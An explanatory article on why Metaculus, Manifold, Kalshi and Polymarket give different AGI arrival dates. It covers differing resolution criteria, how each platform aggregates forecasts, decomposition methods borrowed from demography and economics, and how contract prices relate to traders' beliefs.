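# Why Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket give different dates for AGI

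## The platforms, their AGI questions and the size of the gap

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and companies use the term in different ways. Some of the most quoted forecasts of when AGI will arrive come from websites that let anyone submit an estimate and combine the estimates into a single published number. Four of these platforms have well-known AGI questions. People forecast for points or play money on Metaculus and Manifold, and trade for real money on Kalshi and Polymarket.

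In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave the "first general AI system" an even chance of arriving by February 2033. That same month, Kalshi traders put the chance that some company would announce AGI before 2029 at 64%. If both numbers were answers to "when will AGI arrive?", they would mean that Kalshi traders expected AGI at least four years earlier than Metaculus forecasters did.

### How the platforms work

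Metaculus describes itself as a forecasting platform for "topics of global importance", with categories that include geopolitics, health, law and space. Users don't trade on it. For a question about a date, each forecaster enters a probability distribution, a curve that is higher over the dates they consider more likely. Metaculus combines these curves into a community prediction, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Accurate forecasters earn points and a place on a leaderboard, and only certain tournaments involve money.

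Two Metaculus questions dominate discussion of AGI dates, one on "weakly general" AI and a harder one on the "first general AI system". In October 2026 the first had about 1,800 forecasters and the second about 1,900. Anthony (2020) opened the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020 with a closing date of 1 January 2200. Forecasters can therefore predict a date in the 2060s, and doing so ties up no money.

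Some forecasters on Metaculus are AI systems. In September 2026 an AI system won the site's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time, and others came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points.

On Manifold, anyone can write a question, and people bet on the answer in a play currency called mana. In April 2025, Manifold's page *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* also advertised sweepstakes markets with cash prizes, though this may have changed since. Bettors usually trade with a program called an automated market maker, which will sell "yes" or "no" shares at any moment and raises the price of whichever side people buy. The less mana the program has, the further a single bet moves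 the price.

The person who writes a Manifold question normally decides its outcome, though moderators can step in if needed. Manifold hosts a series of markets on whether AGI will arrive before 2027, before 2028 and so on. In November 2025 a moderator added a rule linking the series to a separate market on the year AGI will arrive. If that market resolves "no" for a given year and every year before it, the market on AGI arriving by the end of that year also resolves "no", while a "yes" only prompts a closer look.

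Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where users trade contracts for real money. A typical contract pays 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. The price comes from an order book, a running list of traders' offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and a trade goes through when two offers match. Most observers read a price of 26 cents as a 26% chance, but this is approximate because fees and the wait for the payout can make the price differ from what traders believe.

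Exchange users trade on much besides AGI. Politics and economic data once made up most of the business, but the exchanges now list tens of thousands of markets on share prices, company figures and other corporate events, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). By the morning of 28 October 2026, a single Polymarket contract on when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would list its shares had drawn $6 million in trades. Another, on the company's market value at the close of trading, had drawn about $3 million. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, a column for the technology publication The Information, reported nearly $10 million of bets on the latest OpenAI model in one week. These events will be over in days or months, so a trader who is good at predicting them can reuse the same money many times before a 2030 AGI contract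 settles.

Forecasting skill can also pay very differently on an exchange than on Metaculus. The Hindustan Times reports that the Kalshi portfolio of FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, started at $100,000 and had gained 6% since June, which is more than the whole Metaculus Cup prize for humans. A developer at Preseen, another AI forecasting firm, turned $35 into $1.94 million over seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Neither example involves AGI contracts, and the developer's return is too unusual to tell us much about ordinary traders, but they do show that some of the same people and software now work on both points-based and real-money platforms.

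### Median dates, probabilities and ladders

The platforms express their forecasts as either dates or probabilities. Metaculus publishes a median date, by which the forecast gives the event a 50% chance of happening, and a range from the date with a 25% chance to the date with a 75% chance. Exchanges fix a deadline and let traders set the probability that the event happens by then. To cover several deadlines, they list a ladder, a set of yes-or-no contracts on the same event with successive cut-off dates.

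On 3 April 2026, Kalshi's contracts on an announcement of AGI by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave a 15% chance of one before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* (Solflare is a cryptocurrency wallet whose app offers Kalshi's contracts.) The differences between these figures imply an 11% chance of an announcement in 2027 and an 18% chance in 2028 or 2029. Because the chance of an announcement before 2030 is below 50%, the traders' median date is after the start of 2030.

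Any median date quoted for this ladder depends on an assumption, stated or not, about how fast probability will build. If it kept building at the 2028 and 2029 pace of 9 points a year, the ladder would reach 50% around September 2030. If it slowed to 2 points a year, the ladder would not reach 50% until January 2033.

The same arithmetic explains why a small gap in probability can be a large gap in years, and the reverse. Suppose Ana and Ben both think that each year adds 2 points to the chance of some event. Ana gives it 50% by the end of 2030 and Ben gives it 44%. They are only 6 points apart, but Ben's median date is the end of 2033, three years after Ana's. Now suppose they both think the event is close and each year adds 30 points. Ana still says 50% by the end of 2030, and Ben says 50% by the end of 2031. Their medians are only one year apart, but Ana would pay 50 cents for the contract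 "before 2031" and Ben would pay 20.

The gap in probability between two forecasts roughly equals the gap in years between their medians multiplied by the percentage points that each year adds near the median. AGI forecasts have long, flat tails, so small differences of opinion about the 2030s can produce medians years apart.

On 18 April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* displayed 2036.4. This is an *expected* year, the average of all possible years weighted by their probabilities. An average can differ a lot from a median when some of the possible dates are far in the future. If a forecaster thinks 2030, 2033 and 2045 are equally likely, the same forecast has a median of 2033 and an average of 2036.

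### What the platforms showed in 2026

The table below lists the main AGI questions. The Manifold and Kalshi readings come from April to June 2026, so the table shows the Metaculus questions twice, once in June for a fair comparison and once in late October. Where possible, the last column gives the chance that the event happens before 2030, so that the questions can be compared on one scale. The Metaculus figures in that column are estimates that assume probability is spread evenly between the published 25%, 50% and 75% dates.

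| Platform and question | What must happen | Published value | Read from, and when | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a language-reasoning test and a school maths exam, and learns an Atari game | Median 23 June 2028 | Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | about 60% |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Same | Median 3 September 2027 | Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | just over 75% |
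| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a long, adversarial Turing test, shows expert knowledge in many fields and assembles a model car | Median February 2033 | Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | about 30% |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Same | Median 8 November 2030 | Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | about 42% |
| Manifold, "first general AI system" | Same rules as the Metaculus question | Expected year 2036.4 | Manifold, 18 April 2026 | not shown |
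| Manifold, AGI by 2030 | One system, shown in public, performs at expert level in at least five fields, learns new tasks and plans on its own | 50% | Manifold, 9 May 2026 | 50% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI ladder | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | Solflare, 3 April 2026 | 44% |
| Kalshi, any-company ladder | Any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | Solflare, 8 June 2026 | 71% |
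| Polymarket, OpenAI before 2027 | OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI | 11 to 15%, one range for Kalshi and Polymarket | Drew, date uncertain | deadline too early |

From April to June, estimates of the chance of AGI before 2030 ranged from about 30% to 71%. Traders on Kalshi's any-company ladder put the chance of AGI by the start of 2029 above 50%, while Metaculus forecasters did not reach 50% for the first general AI system until 2033. Including Manifold's 2036 would widen the gap, but that figure is an average, not the date by which the chance reaches 50%.

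Some of these entries are more reliable than others. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* had ten traders and a turnover of 291 mana when it stood at 50%. Question writers commonly start new markets at 50%, so the price may be little more than the opening guess. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question had a turnover of about 12,000 mana and 23 traders, far fewer than the 1,900 forecasters at Metaculus. The Polymarket entry is the least reliable. Drew gave a range of 11 to 15% for an OpenAI announcement "next year", which probably means a deadline at the start of 2027. That reading fits Kalshi's price for the same deadline, which was 15% in April.

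The two Kalshi ladders share a platform, a currency and a way of setting prices. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces the rule for the any-company contract, under which any firm, public or private, can trigger a payout by stating explicitly that it has achieved AGI. An announcement by OpenAI would count, so this contract should never be cheaper than the OpenAI one. For a deadline at the start of 2030, it cost 27 cents more. Taken at face value, the gap means traders saw roughly a one-in-four chance that another company would announce AGI by then and OpenAI would not. Some of the gap may only reflect traders changing their minds in the two months between the readings.

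The date of a reading matters as much for Metaculus. Between June and October 2026, its median for the first general AI system moved from February 2033 to November 2030. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the median for the same question had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a year. By 30 October 2025 it had moved later again, to June 2033. Over the twelve months to October 2026, the median for the weakly general question went from October 2027 to June 2028 and back to September 2027. Comparing one platform's spring figure with another's autumn figure can therefore show a gap of years that comes only from the difference in dates.

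The October figures may be out of date. On 18 November 2026 the blogger thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were re-evaluating their forecasts after a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Thezvi also noted that people who argue about timelines often have different milestones in mind, and that careful forecasters say which one they mean.

On 26 October, Metaculus gave 23 September 2026 as the date by which weakly general AI had a 25% chance of having arrived. A quarter of the crowd's probability was therefore on dates that had already passed, though the question was still open. Some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts. Others may think that an existing system already meets the rules and that Metaculus will later resolve the question with an earlier date. If so, part of the forecast is about how Metaculus will apply its rules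 to existing systems rather than how fast AI will improve.

### One chart for unlike questions

Many readers see these questions only in combined form. The AGI Timelines Dashboard, from the software group Goodheart Labs, gathers forecasts from several platforms into one interactive display. Longterm Wiki's page *AGI Timelines Dashboard* lists Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi among the dashboard's sources and describes median years and probability distributions for milestones including weakly general AI, general AI and passing a Turing test. Visitors can download the underlying data. The dashboard also combines the forecasts into one overall date, which was 2031 in early 2026.

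Averaging forecasts of the same event often improves them, because different people's errors partly cancel out. But a forecaster who expects a system to pass a set of written tests in 2027 may not disagree with one who expects an expert-level system with robotic capabilities in 2030, so averaging their dates wouldn't cancel out any errors. As of October 2026, the midpoint between Metaculus's two medians is early April 2029. The crowd puts most of its probability for weakly general AI before that date and most of its probability for the first general AI system after it, so the midpoint doesn't represent its forecast for either event.

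A combined date can also move later when AI advances. If the weakly general question closed tomorrow because its milestone had been reached, and dropped out of a plain average, the combined date would move from April 2029 to November 2030. Goodheart Labs might handle this case better, but any method has to decide how much a weaker milestone should count towards a stronger one, and the data don't show what that weight should be.

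The chart still shows whether forecasts are moving earlier or later, but neither it nor the table above can explain why the platforms' dates differ or how much each cause contributes. Metaculus has the demanding question with the late date, while the exchanges have contracts on company announcements. If Kalshi's traders seem to expect AGI sooner than Metaculus's forecasters, the reason could be that they are forecasting different events. It could also be the people involved, their incentives or the method that turns their opinions into a number. The months between readings make the comparison harder still. Even Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question, the only case where two platforms share a set of rules, differs from the original in crowd size, date and type of average.

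## How a gap between platforms can be split into parts

In June 2026, the forecast probability of AGI before 2030 was 71% on Kalshi and about 30% on Metaculus. The two questions differ in platform and in resolution criteria, the written rules that decide when a question is settled and how. Kalshi's contract requires a company's announcement, while the Metaculus question requires a system that passes a set of tests.

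It helps to write a published probability as m(platform, criteria), a number that depends on where people forecast and on what they forecast. The June comparison is then:

m(Kalshi, announcement) − m(Metaculus, tests) = 71 − 30 = 41 points

The platform and the criteria both change at once, so nobody can trace the 41 points to either. The criteria could even add 60 points while the platforms take away 19. A year of daily readings from both sites would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show what causes it.

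### Four numbers instead of two

We can separate the causes only if each platform has forecasts on both questions. The invented numbers below give the chance of AGI by 2030 on two imaginary platforms, A and B.

| | A's criteria | B's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 30% | 50% |
| Platform B | 40% | 70% |

The two numbers in a row differ only in their criteria, so the gap between them is the definition effect, while the two in a column differ only in platform, so the gap is the platform effect. All four numbers need to have the same deadline and be read on the same date, because in a few months one platform's forecast can move by more than the smallest difference in this table, as Metaculus's did in 2026.

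A newspaper would report a gap of 40 points, from A's 30% to B's 70%. If we change the criteria first, A's number rises from 30% to 50%, and switching to platform B then raises it to 70%, so the definition effect and the platform effect are 20 points each. If we change the platform first, the number rises from 30% to 40%, and changing the criteria then raises it to 70%, so the definition effect is 30 points and the platform effect is 10. Averaging the two orders gives a definition effect of 25 points and a platform effect of 15.

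The routes disagree because the criteria matter more on one platform than on the other. B's criteria might require only that a company announce AGI. If B's users expect companies to rush that announcement, the looser criteria would raise their forecast by 30 points, while A's users, who expect companies to be more careful, would raise theirs by 20. The 10-point difference is the *interaction*, the part of the gap that appears only when platform and criteria change together.

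Both routes are valid because they answer different questions. B's number would fall by 30 points if it adopted A's criteria, while A's would rise by 20 if it adopted B's. How much of the gap is "due to definitions" therefore depends on which change is meant.

### What demographers and economists do about it

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa faced the same problem with death rates. She wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' rates came from one population being older, and how much from people of the same age dying at different rates. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes two versions of her method. One weights each factor by the average of the two populations, which gives the same result as averaging the two routes. The other reports the interaction as a third component.

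Kitagawa could calculate the off-diagonal cells by applying one population's death rates at each age to the other population's age structure. There is no such formula for how Kalshi's traders would answer Metaculus's question, so researchers have to ask them.

Economists use a close relative of her method called the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, after two papers from 1973. It splits the wage gap between, say, men and women into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the two methods coincide exactly when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the economist fits an ordinary linear regression.

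The economists' version has the same two routes. Biewen (2012) explains in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* that one route corresponds to ending discrimination by raising women's pay rates to men's, and the other to ending it by lowering men's pay rates to women's. Neither is easy to justify as the correct thought experiment. Biewen also proves that the routes agree only if the interaction is zero.

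In Biewen's data on German incomes, changes in what the labour market paid for given characteristics would alone have produced about 35% of the rise in inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006, and changes in the tax system alone about 25%. Together they produced only 48%, because the labour market changes left fewer people with enough income for the tax changes to affect. The share Biewen would have attributed to the tax system ranged from 13% to 28%, depending on the order in which he introduced the changes.

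He recommends reporting the interaction separately. In the invented table, the criteria alone account for 20 points, the platform alone for 10 and the interaction for 10. His formula gives the same split whichever change is made first, but the split still depends on the starting point. If we start from B's 70% and work back to A's 30%, the criteria alone account for 30 points and the platform alone for 20. Together these exceed the 40-point gap, so the interaction is minus 10.

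In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) prefer to average using the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a team's earnings. Each player gets the average of what they add over every order in which the players could join. Anthony Shorrocks brought the idea to the study of inequality, most fully in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (2013). With criteria and platform as the two players, criteria gets 25 and platform gets 15, because each receives the effect of changing it alone plus half of the interaction.

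Audoly and colleagues point out that only this rule meets four conditions at once: the shares add up to the total, the order of the factors doesn't matter, a factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and the shares scale and add in step with the outcome. Biewen objects to such splits because nothing justifies assigning the interaction to either factor, in whole or in part. His advice seems better for comparing platforms, since four numbers are few enough to print. But for a reader who insists on one split, 25 and 15 is reasonable, provided the interaction is reported next to it.

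The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024), a paper on causal inference, extends its decomposition from plain differences to the logarithms of probabilities and of odds. On a ratio scale, B's criteria multiply platform A's number by 1.67 and platform B's by 1.75, so they seem to affect the two platforms almost equally, although the numbers in the table are the same.

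### When a cell is missing

Platforms usually supply only two numbers, each crowd's forecast on its own question. A third number, one crowd's forecast on the other's question, allows one way of splitting the gap but leaves the interaction between crowd and question unknown. For example, Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question shows what Manifold's bettors predict under Metaculus's criteria, but not what Metaculus's forecasters would predict on a question written by Manifold's users.

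Logic sometimes limits what the missing number can be. If every system that meets criteria A must also meet criteria B, then A cannot be more likely than B. Gebele and Matthes (2026) call such pairs subset relations in their study of prediction markets, *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*. In their example, J.D. Vance winning the 2028 US presidential election implies a Republican winning it. If the Vance contract cost more than the Republican one, a trader could buy "yes" on the Republican and "no" on Vance for less than a dollar in total and collect at least a dollar whatever happened.

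In the invented table, suppose that A's criteria imply B's and that we don't know platform B's number for A's criteria. That number can't exceed B's 70%, so the platform effect could be anything from minus 30 to plus 40 points, which is too wide a range to be useful. Contracts with criteria close to A's can narrow it. Suppose platform B also lists a slightly looser version of A's criteria at 45% and a slightly stricter one at 25%. The missing number must lie between them, so the definition effect on platform B is 25 to 45 points and the platform effect is minus 5 to plus 15. On this route, the criteria therefore matter more than the platform. A contract with the same criteria but an earlier deadline can also give the lower limit, since AGI by 2028 implies AGI by 2030.

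These limits assume that the implication is exact, which is less common than it appears. In the 2024 US presidential election, Kalshi's contract on Donald Trump paid out on his inauguration, and Polymarket's paid out on the television networks calling the race for him. Gebele and Matthes treat Kalshi's contract as the narrower of the two, but they acknowledge in a footnote that a candidate could conceivably take office after the networks had declared him the loser.

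For AGI, neither event in the opening comparison implies the other. A company could announce AGI with a system that can't assemble a model car, and another system could pass every Metaculus test while its maker avoided the word. Even between Metaculus's own two questions, meeting the harder one doesn't quite guarantee meeting the easier one, because the harder one doesn't require the Atari game.

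The limits also assume that a platform's forecasts are consistent with one another. On an exchange, traders have a financial reason to correct inconsistencies when the profit exceeds the fees and is worth the wait. On Metaculus, consistency depends on forecasters noticing inconsistencies and correcting them.

A more direct way to fill the cell is to put A's question to B's users. A bridge question does this by resolving the same way as a question on another platform. Manifold's copy is not quite a bridge because it applies the same criteria as Metaculus instead of following Metaculus's decision, so whoever settles it could read those criteria differently. If a platform listed both a copy and a bridge, the difference between their prices would give some idea of how much the choice of judge matters.

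A bridge can fill the cell only if its traders resemble the people who set the platform's other prices, which is doubtful when the copy has 23 traders. They must also form their own estimates, but seeing a bridge question encourages them to look up the other platform's number.

Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, can be used to estimate the missing number. Suppose platform B's users give a 70% chance that a system will meet B's criteria by 2030, and a 57% chance that, if one does, it will also meet A's stricter criteria by then. Multiplying the two gives about 40%, the missing number in the table. If a system could meet A's criteria without meeting B's, the chance of that has to be added. If B's users thought there was a 10% chance of this in the 30% of cases where B's criteria aren't met, the total would be 43%.

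The nearest real example is Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*. After Metaculus resolves its question on the first general AI system, the market resolves "no" if its author is comfortable calling that system AGI. In April 2026 it stood at 76% after trades by seven people, which, taken literally, means about a one-in-four chance that the system would deserve to be called AGI.

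Multiplying Metaculus's 30% by this 24% doesn't give a valid 7% chance of "real" AGI before 2030. Both probabilities would have to come from the same crowd and share a deadline, but the 30% comes from Metaculus and the 24% from Manifold, whose question has no deadline. The deadline matters because a system that passes the tests in 2028 may well be less general than one that passes them in 2045. The outcome also depends on one person's opinion of a system that doesn't exist yet.

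Some questions ask about the time between two milestones. In February 2025, the page for Anthony's question listed two of these. The crowd expected 42.2 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and 19.7 months between weak AGI and a superintelligent "oracle". Manifold has a market on whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months. Its users vote in monthly polls to decide when each has arrived. None of these questions measures the lag between two definitions of AGI, but a question about Metaculus's weaker and harder milestones could. If a platform had forecasts for the date of one milestone and the lag to the next, we could estimate its date for the second without a separate question.

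Adding the median lag between two milestones to the median date of the weaker one can give the wrong median date for the harder one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the weaker milestone arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2040. They also give a 60% chance that the harder milestone follows one year later and a 40% chance that it follows eleven years later. The medians are 2030 and one year, which add up to 2031. If the date and the lag are independent, the chance of the harder milestone by 2031 is only 36%, and its median date is 2041. If a late date always goes with a long lag, the chance is 60% and the median is 2031. A lag question can therefore be used to find the harder milestone's median date only with an assumption about how the lag depends on the date, which published medians don't provide.

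### What the platform effect contains

Even a complete table doesn't explain one of the two causes of the gap, the platform effect, which is whatever difference remains when the criteria are the same. Platforms differ in their mechanisms (the procedures that turn individual forecasts or trades into one published number), in the people they attract, and in how they reward them. The platform effect includes all of these differences, along with users' guesses about who will judge the outcome, and how.

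One part of the gap comes from incentives, which have a problem specific to AGI. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that a market can't reward a correct prediction of an event that prevents the payout, and many people think human-level AI could lead to human extinction. Somebody who expects AGI in 2029 and expects to be dead by 2030 has little reason to buy the contract. Metaculus points would be just as useless to them, but they can enter an honest forecast there for free.

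The judge can belong on either side of the table, depending on whether the written criteria name one. If they do, changing the judge means changing the criteria. If they don't, users have to rely on what they know about the platform. On Kalshi, a committee reviews the outcome. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome, and it stands unless someone challenges it within two hours.

Two commenters on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had different events in mind. The market's description linked to the Metaculus question on weakly general AI but required "industry experts" to agree that the milestone had been reached. One commenter refused to bet because they thought such experts were biased. The other bet 500 mana on "no", citing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single unified system, both of which come from the Metaculus rules.

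Comparing existing platforms can't separate the effects of these ingredients, because each platform has its own fixed combination. If four platforms asked the same AGI question, we would have three differences between their numbers and at least four ingredients to explain them, even before allowing for interactions. Kalshi and Polymarket are the most alike, since both use real money and order books. But Gebele and Matthes note that Kalshi mainly serves Americans while Polymarket operates under other regulatory constraints, and the two settle outcomes differently. If their prices for the same question differ, the cause could be the traders or the settlement process.

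Comparing a platform with its own past looks more promising, since the name and much of the audience stay the same. Polymarket switched from an automated market maker to an order book around 2022, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the mechanism, because the US derivatives regulator took action against Polymarket in January of that year. That action affected what the platform could offer and probably who could trade there. Separating these effects requires changing one factor while holding the others constant, for instance by randomly assigning people from one pool to a market or a poll.

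### Copying and selection

Even real numbers in all four cells can mislead if forecasters on one platform copy the other. Suppose platform A's forecast is 30%, and platform B's users, asked about A's criteria, would say 40% on their own. If they see A's forecast and settle halfway, at 35%, the platform effect under A's criteria appears to be 5 points instead of 10. If B's forecast on its own question stays at 70%, the definition effect on that route grows from 30 points to 35. Copying has then moved 5 points from the platform effect to the definition effect, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

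Bettors can easily copy another platform's forecast, and doing so is often sensible. The Manifold market on weak AGI quoted Metaculus's date in its first sentence, so every bettor saw it before placing a bet. A program could also copy the Metaculus date by betting towards it whenever the two platforms differ. Close agreement between platforms is therefore weak evidence that the platform effect is small. Checking which forecast moves first might help detect copying, but one would also move first if the two crowds read the same news at different speeds.

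Gebele and Matthes deal with an extreme form of this by excluding sites whose prices mechanically follow outside odds. They also exclude Metaculus and Manifold because these platforms don't use real money. Their data cover more than 100,000 events, but not the one pair of platforms that share a full set of AGI rules.

Their data contain few *matched questions*, meaning questions on different platforms with the same or nearly the same criteria and deadline. Only about 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related counterpart on another platform. The typical market lasted just over a day, while those with a counterpart usually ran for several weeks and concerned prominent events. People listed these questions on more than one platform, presumably because many cared about them and the rules were clear enough to write down again.

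An average platform effect from such a sample may not apply to AGI questions. Large crowds and clear rules probably bring platforms' forecasts closer together, so the sample could understate the effect for a vague, thinly traded question. Traders also have less reason to correct a price they think is wrong when the payout is years away.

Some questions that have been matched across platforms also differ in what they measure. Kalshi and Polymarket both list markets on the highest temperature in New York City, but Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures. Gebele and Matthes's software labelled the markets as equivalent, and so did the person checking its work. Any price difference caused by the choice of station would then have counted as a platform effect. The risk of this kind of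 mistake is surely greater when matching questions about whether a machine is generally intelligent.

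## How the same beliefs produce different numbers on different platforms

Suppose five people estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 30%, and the mean is 42%. A mean that counts the last person three times, perhaps because they have three times as much money to bet, is about 56%.

Anyone who converted these numbers into dates would think the crowds disagree about AI. If the probability rose 3 points each year after 2030, a 42% forecast would reach 50% in 2033 and a 30% forecast in 2037. The 56% forecast would have passed 50% before the end of 2030.

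Metaculus's method for yes-or-no questions resembles the median of the five, while its method for dates is probably closer to the plain mean. A price on Kalshi or Polymarket is more like the mean weighted toward people with more money.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus's FAQ describes the community prediction as a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The site keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. By default the site leaves out bots, so the AI systems that now place highly in its tournaments shouldn't affect its published AGI dates.

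In the FAQ's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the community prediction falls to 50%, halfway between the other two forecasts, although neither has changed.

Recency matters a lot in a crowd this small. If our five people forecast in order from lowest (10%) to highest (90%), the weighted median is 60%. If they forecast in the opposite order, it is 20%.

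Even in a large crowd, the newest forecasts get far more weight than their share. If all of the roughly 1,900 forecasts on the harder AGI question were still active in October 2026, the newest 60 or so held half the total weight. A few dozen people reacting to a new model can therefore move the community prediction by years, even if most forecasters don't update. This may partly explain why the median moved so far between June and October.

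The weights also help explain why, on 26 October, a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI was on dates before 23 September. Old forecasts could account for all of this only if they held at least a quarter of the weight. With 1,800 active forecasts, that would require fewer than about 110 people to have updated since 23 September. If more had, some people must have put probability on past dates, deliberately or carelessly.

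Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically if the forecaster doesn't renew it, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime. On a question that lasts a few months, this removes old forecasts quickly. But the weakly general question runs from 2020 to 2200, so a forecast made in 2026 would by default stand for 18 years, until 2044, and only its shrinking weight would limit its influence.

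For date questions, Metaculus combines whole curves rather than single percentages. It appears to average them, using the same recency weights. If so, the community's chance of AGI by any given date is the weighted mean of everybody's chances, which is 42% for our five people with equal weights. Taking the median at each date would give 30%. The headline date is where the combined curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the date the middle forecaster would give.

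Metaculus forecasters do not bet money. According to Metaculus's guide to forecasting, users get the best score by entering the probability they actually believe. Someone who is sure of their forecast gets no more weight in the combined forecast than someone who is guessing, unless they updated more recently.

### What a contract price measures

On an exchange, people who are more confident or have more money have more influence on the price. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) worked out when the price equals the average belief. They assumed that traders have *logarithmic utility*, meaning that doubling their money gives them the same added satisfaction whether they start with $1,000 or $10,000.

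Take a trader with wealth w who thinks the event has probability p, and a contract that costs q. The number of contracts that gives this trader the highest expected utility is:

w × (p − q) / (q × (1 − q))

At a price of 45 cents, a trader with $1,000 who thinks the probability is 60% would buy about 606 Yes contracts for $273. With the same $1,000, a trader who thinks it is 90% would buy about 1,818 for $818. A trader who thinks the probability is below the price would bet on No.

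Every Yes contract needs a No on the other side, so the price settles where demand for Yes equals demand for No. With this formula, that price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. If our five people are equally rich, the price is 42 cents. If the person at 90% has three times as much money as each of the others, it is 56 cents.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that weighting by wealth could make prices more accurate if people who forecast well become richer over time. That argument is weaker for AGI contracts because most of the money on Kalshi and Polymarket comes from people who bet on sports, politics or company news, and being right about those may be weak evidence that they can predict when a company will announce AGI.

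They also tried other attitudes to risk. When traders' beliefs were spread over 10 percentage points, the price usually stayed within a point of the mean, but the difference grew when they doubled the spread. More cautious traders pushed prices towards 0 or 1 dollar, and less cautious traders pushed them towards 50 cents. The beliefs of our five people span 80 points, so the price could be much further from their mean.

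### How far a price can be from the average belief

Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* considers risk-neutral traders, who care only about expected profit. They bet their whole budget whenever the price differs from their belief, however slightly. At a price of 45 cents, a trader who believes the probability is 46% and one who believes it is 99% will therefore both spend their whole budget on "yes".

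At that price, a dollar buys 2.22 Yes contracts or 1.82 No contracts, so the numbers of Yes and No contracts match only if 45% of the money is on Yes. The price therefore equals the share of the money on Yes. Two of our five people think the event is more likely than not, and with equal budgets the price would be 40 cents. It would stay at 40 cents if the person at 90% moved to 61%, even though the mean belief would fall from 42% to 36%.

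Manski's result sets limits on the mean belief behind a price. Suppose the price is q and budgets are unrelated to beliefs. The mean is lowest when the people backing Yes believe the chance is just above q and everyone else believes it is zero, which gives q × q, or q². It is highest when everyone backing Yes is certain and everyone else believes the chance is just below q, which gives q + (1 − q) × q, or 2q − q².

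Under Manski's assumptions, a price of 45 cents means the average trader's belief could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2030 stood at 44 cents in April 2026, so the range for its traders was about the same.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz object that Manski's traders are a special case that produces the most extreme results in their calculations. Few people would bet everything they own because they disagree with a price by one point. They tested their own view on the 2004 US presidential election. The evening before, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, while polls showed that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Under every combination of beliefs and attitudes to risk they tried, the mean belief that fitted both numbers was close to 55%.

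That test is favourable because the election was one day away and a price near 50 cents is usually close to the mean belief under any model. Manski's assumption also seems more realistic for a small budget than for a person's whole wealth. Someone who decides to "put $200 on OpenAI announcing AGI" may bet that amount whether they think the chance is 60% or 90%. The limits of 20% and 70% are probably much wider than the real uncertainty, but a gap of several points between a price and traders' average belief would not be surprising.

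Manifold's price depends partly on the order in which people bet. A user with enough mana can keep betting until the price matches their own belief. If each of our five people did this once, the final price would be the last person's belief, anywhere from 10% to 90%. Others can bet to move the price back, but in a market with ten traders, no one may do so. A user who is wrong loses only mana and some reputation.

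### The cost of waiting for a payout

The models so far assume that the bet settles immediately. A contract on AGI before 2030 can tie up money for years, and traders who could earn interest elsewhere will want compensation for the wait.

If someone can earn interest at a rate r and the contract settles in T years, a dollar paid at settlement is worth d = exp(−rT) to them today. At 4% a year for four years, d is about 0.85, so they would pay about 85 cents for a guaranteed dollar.

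A Yes contract is worth p × d to a person who believes the chance is p. If p is 45%, that is about 38 cents, and they will buy Yes only below that price. A No contract is worth (1 − p) × d to them, or about 47 cents. No costs 1 dollar minus the price of Yes, so they will buy No only when Yes costs more than 1 − (1 − p) × d, or about 53 cents.

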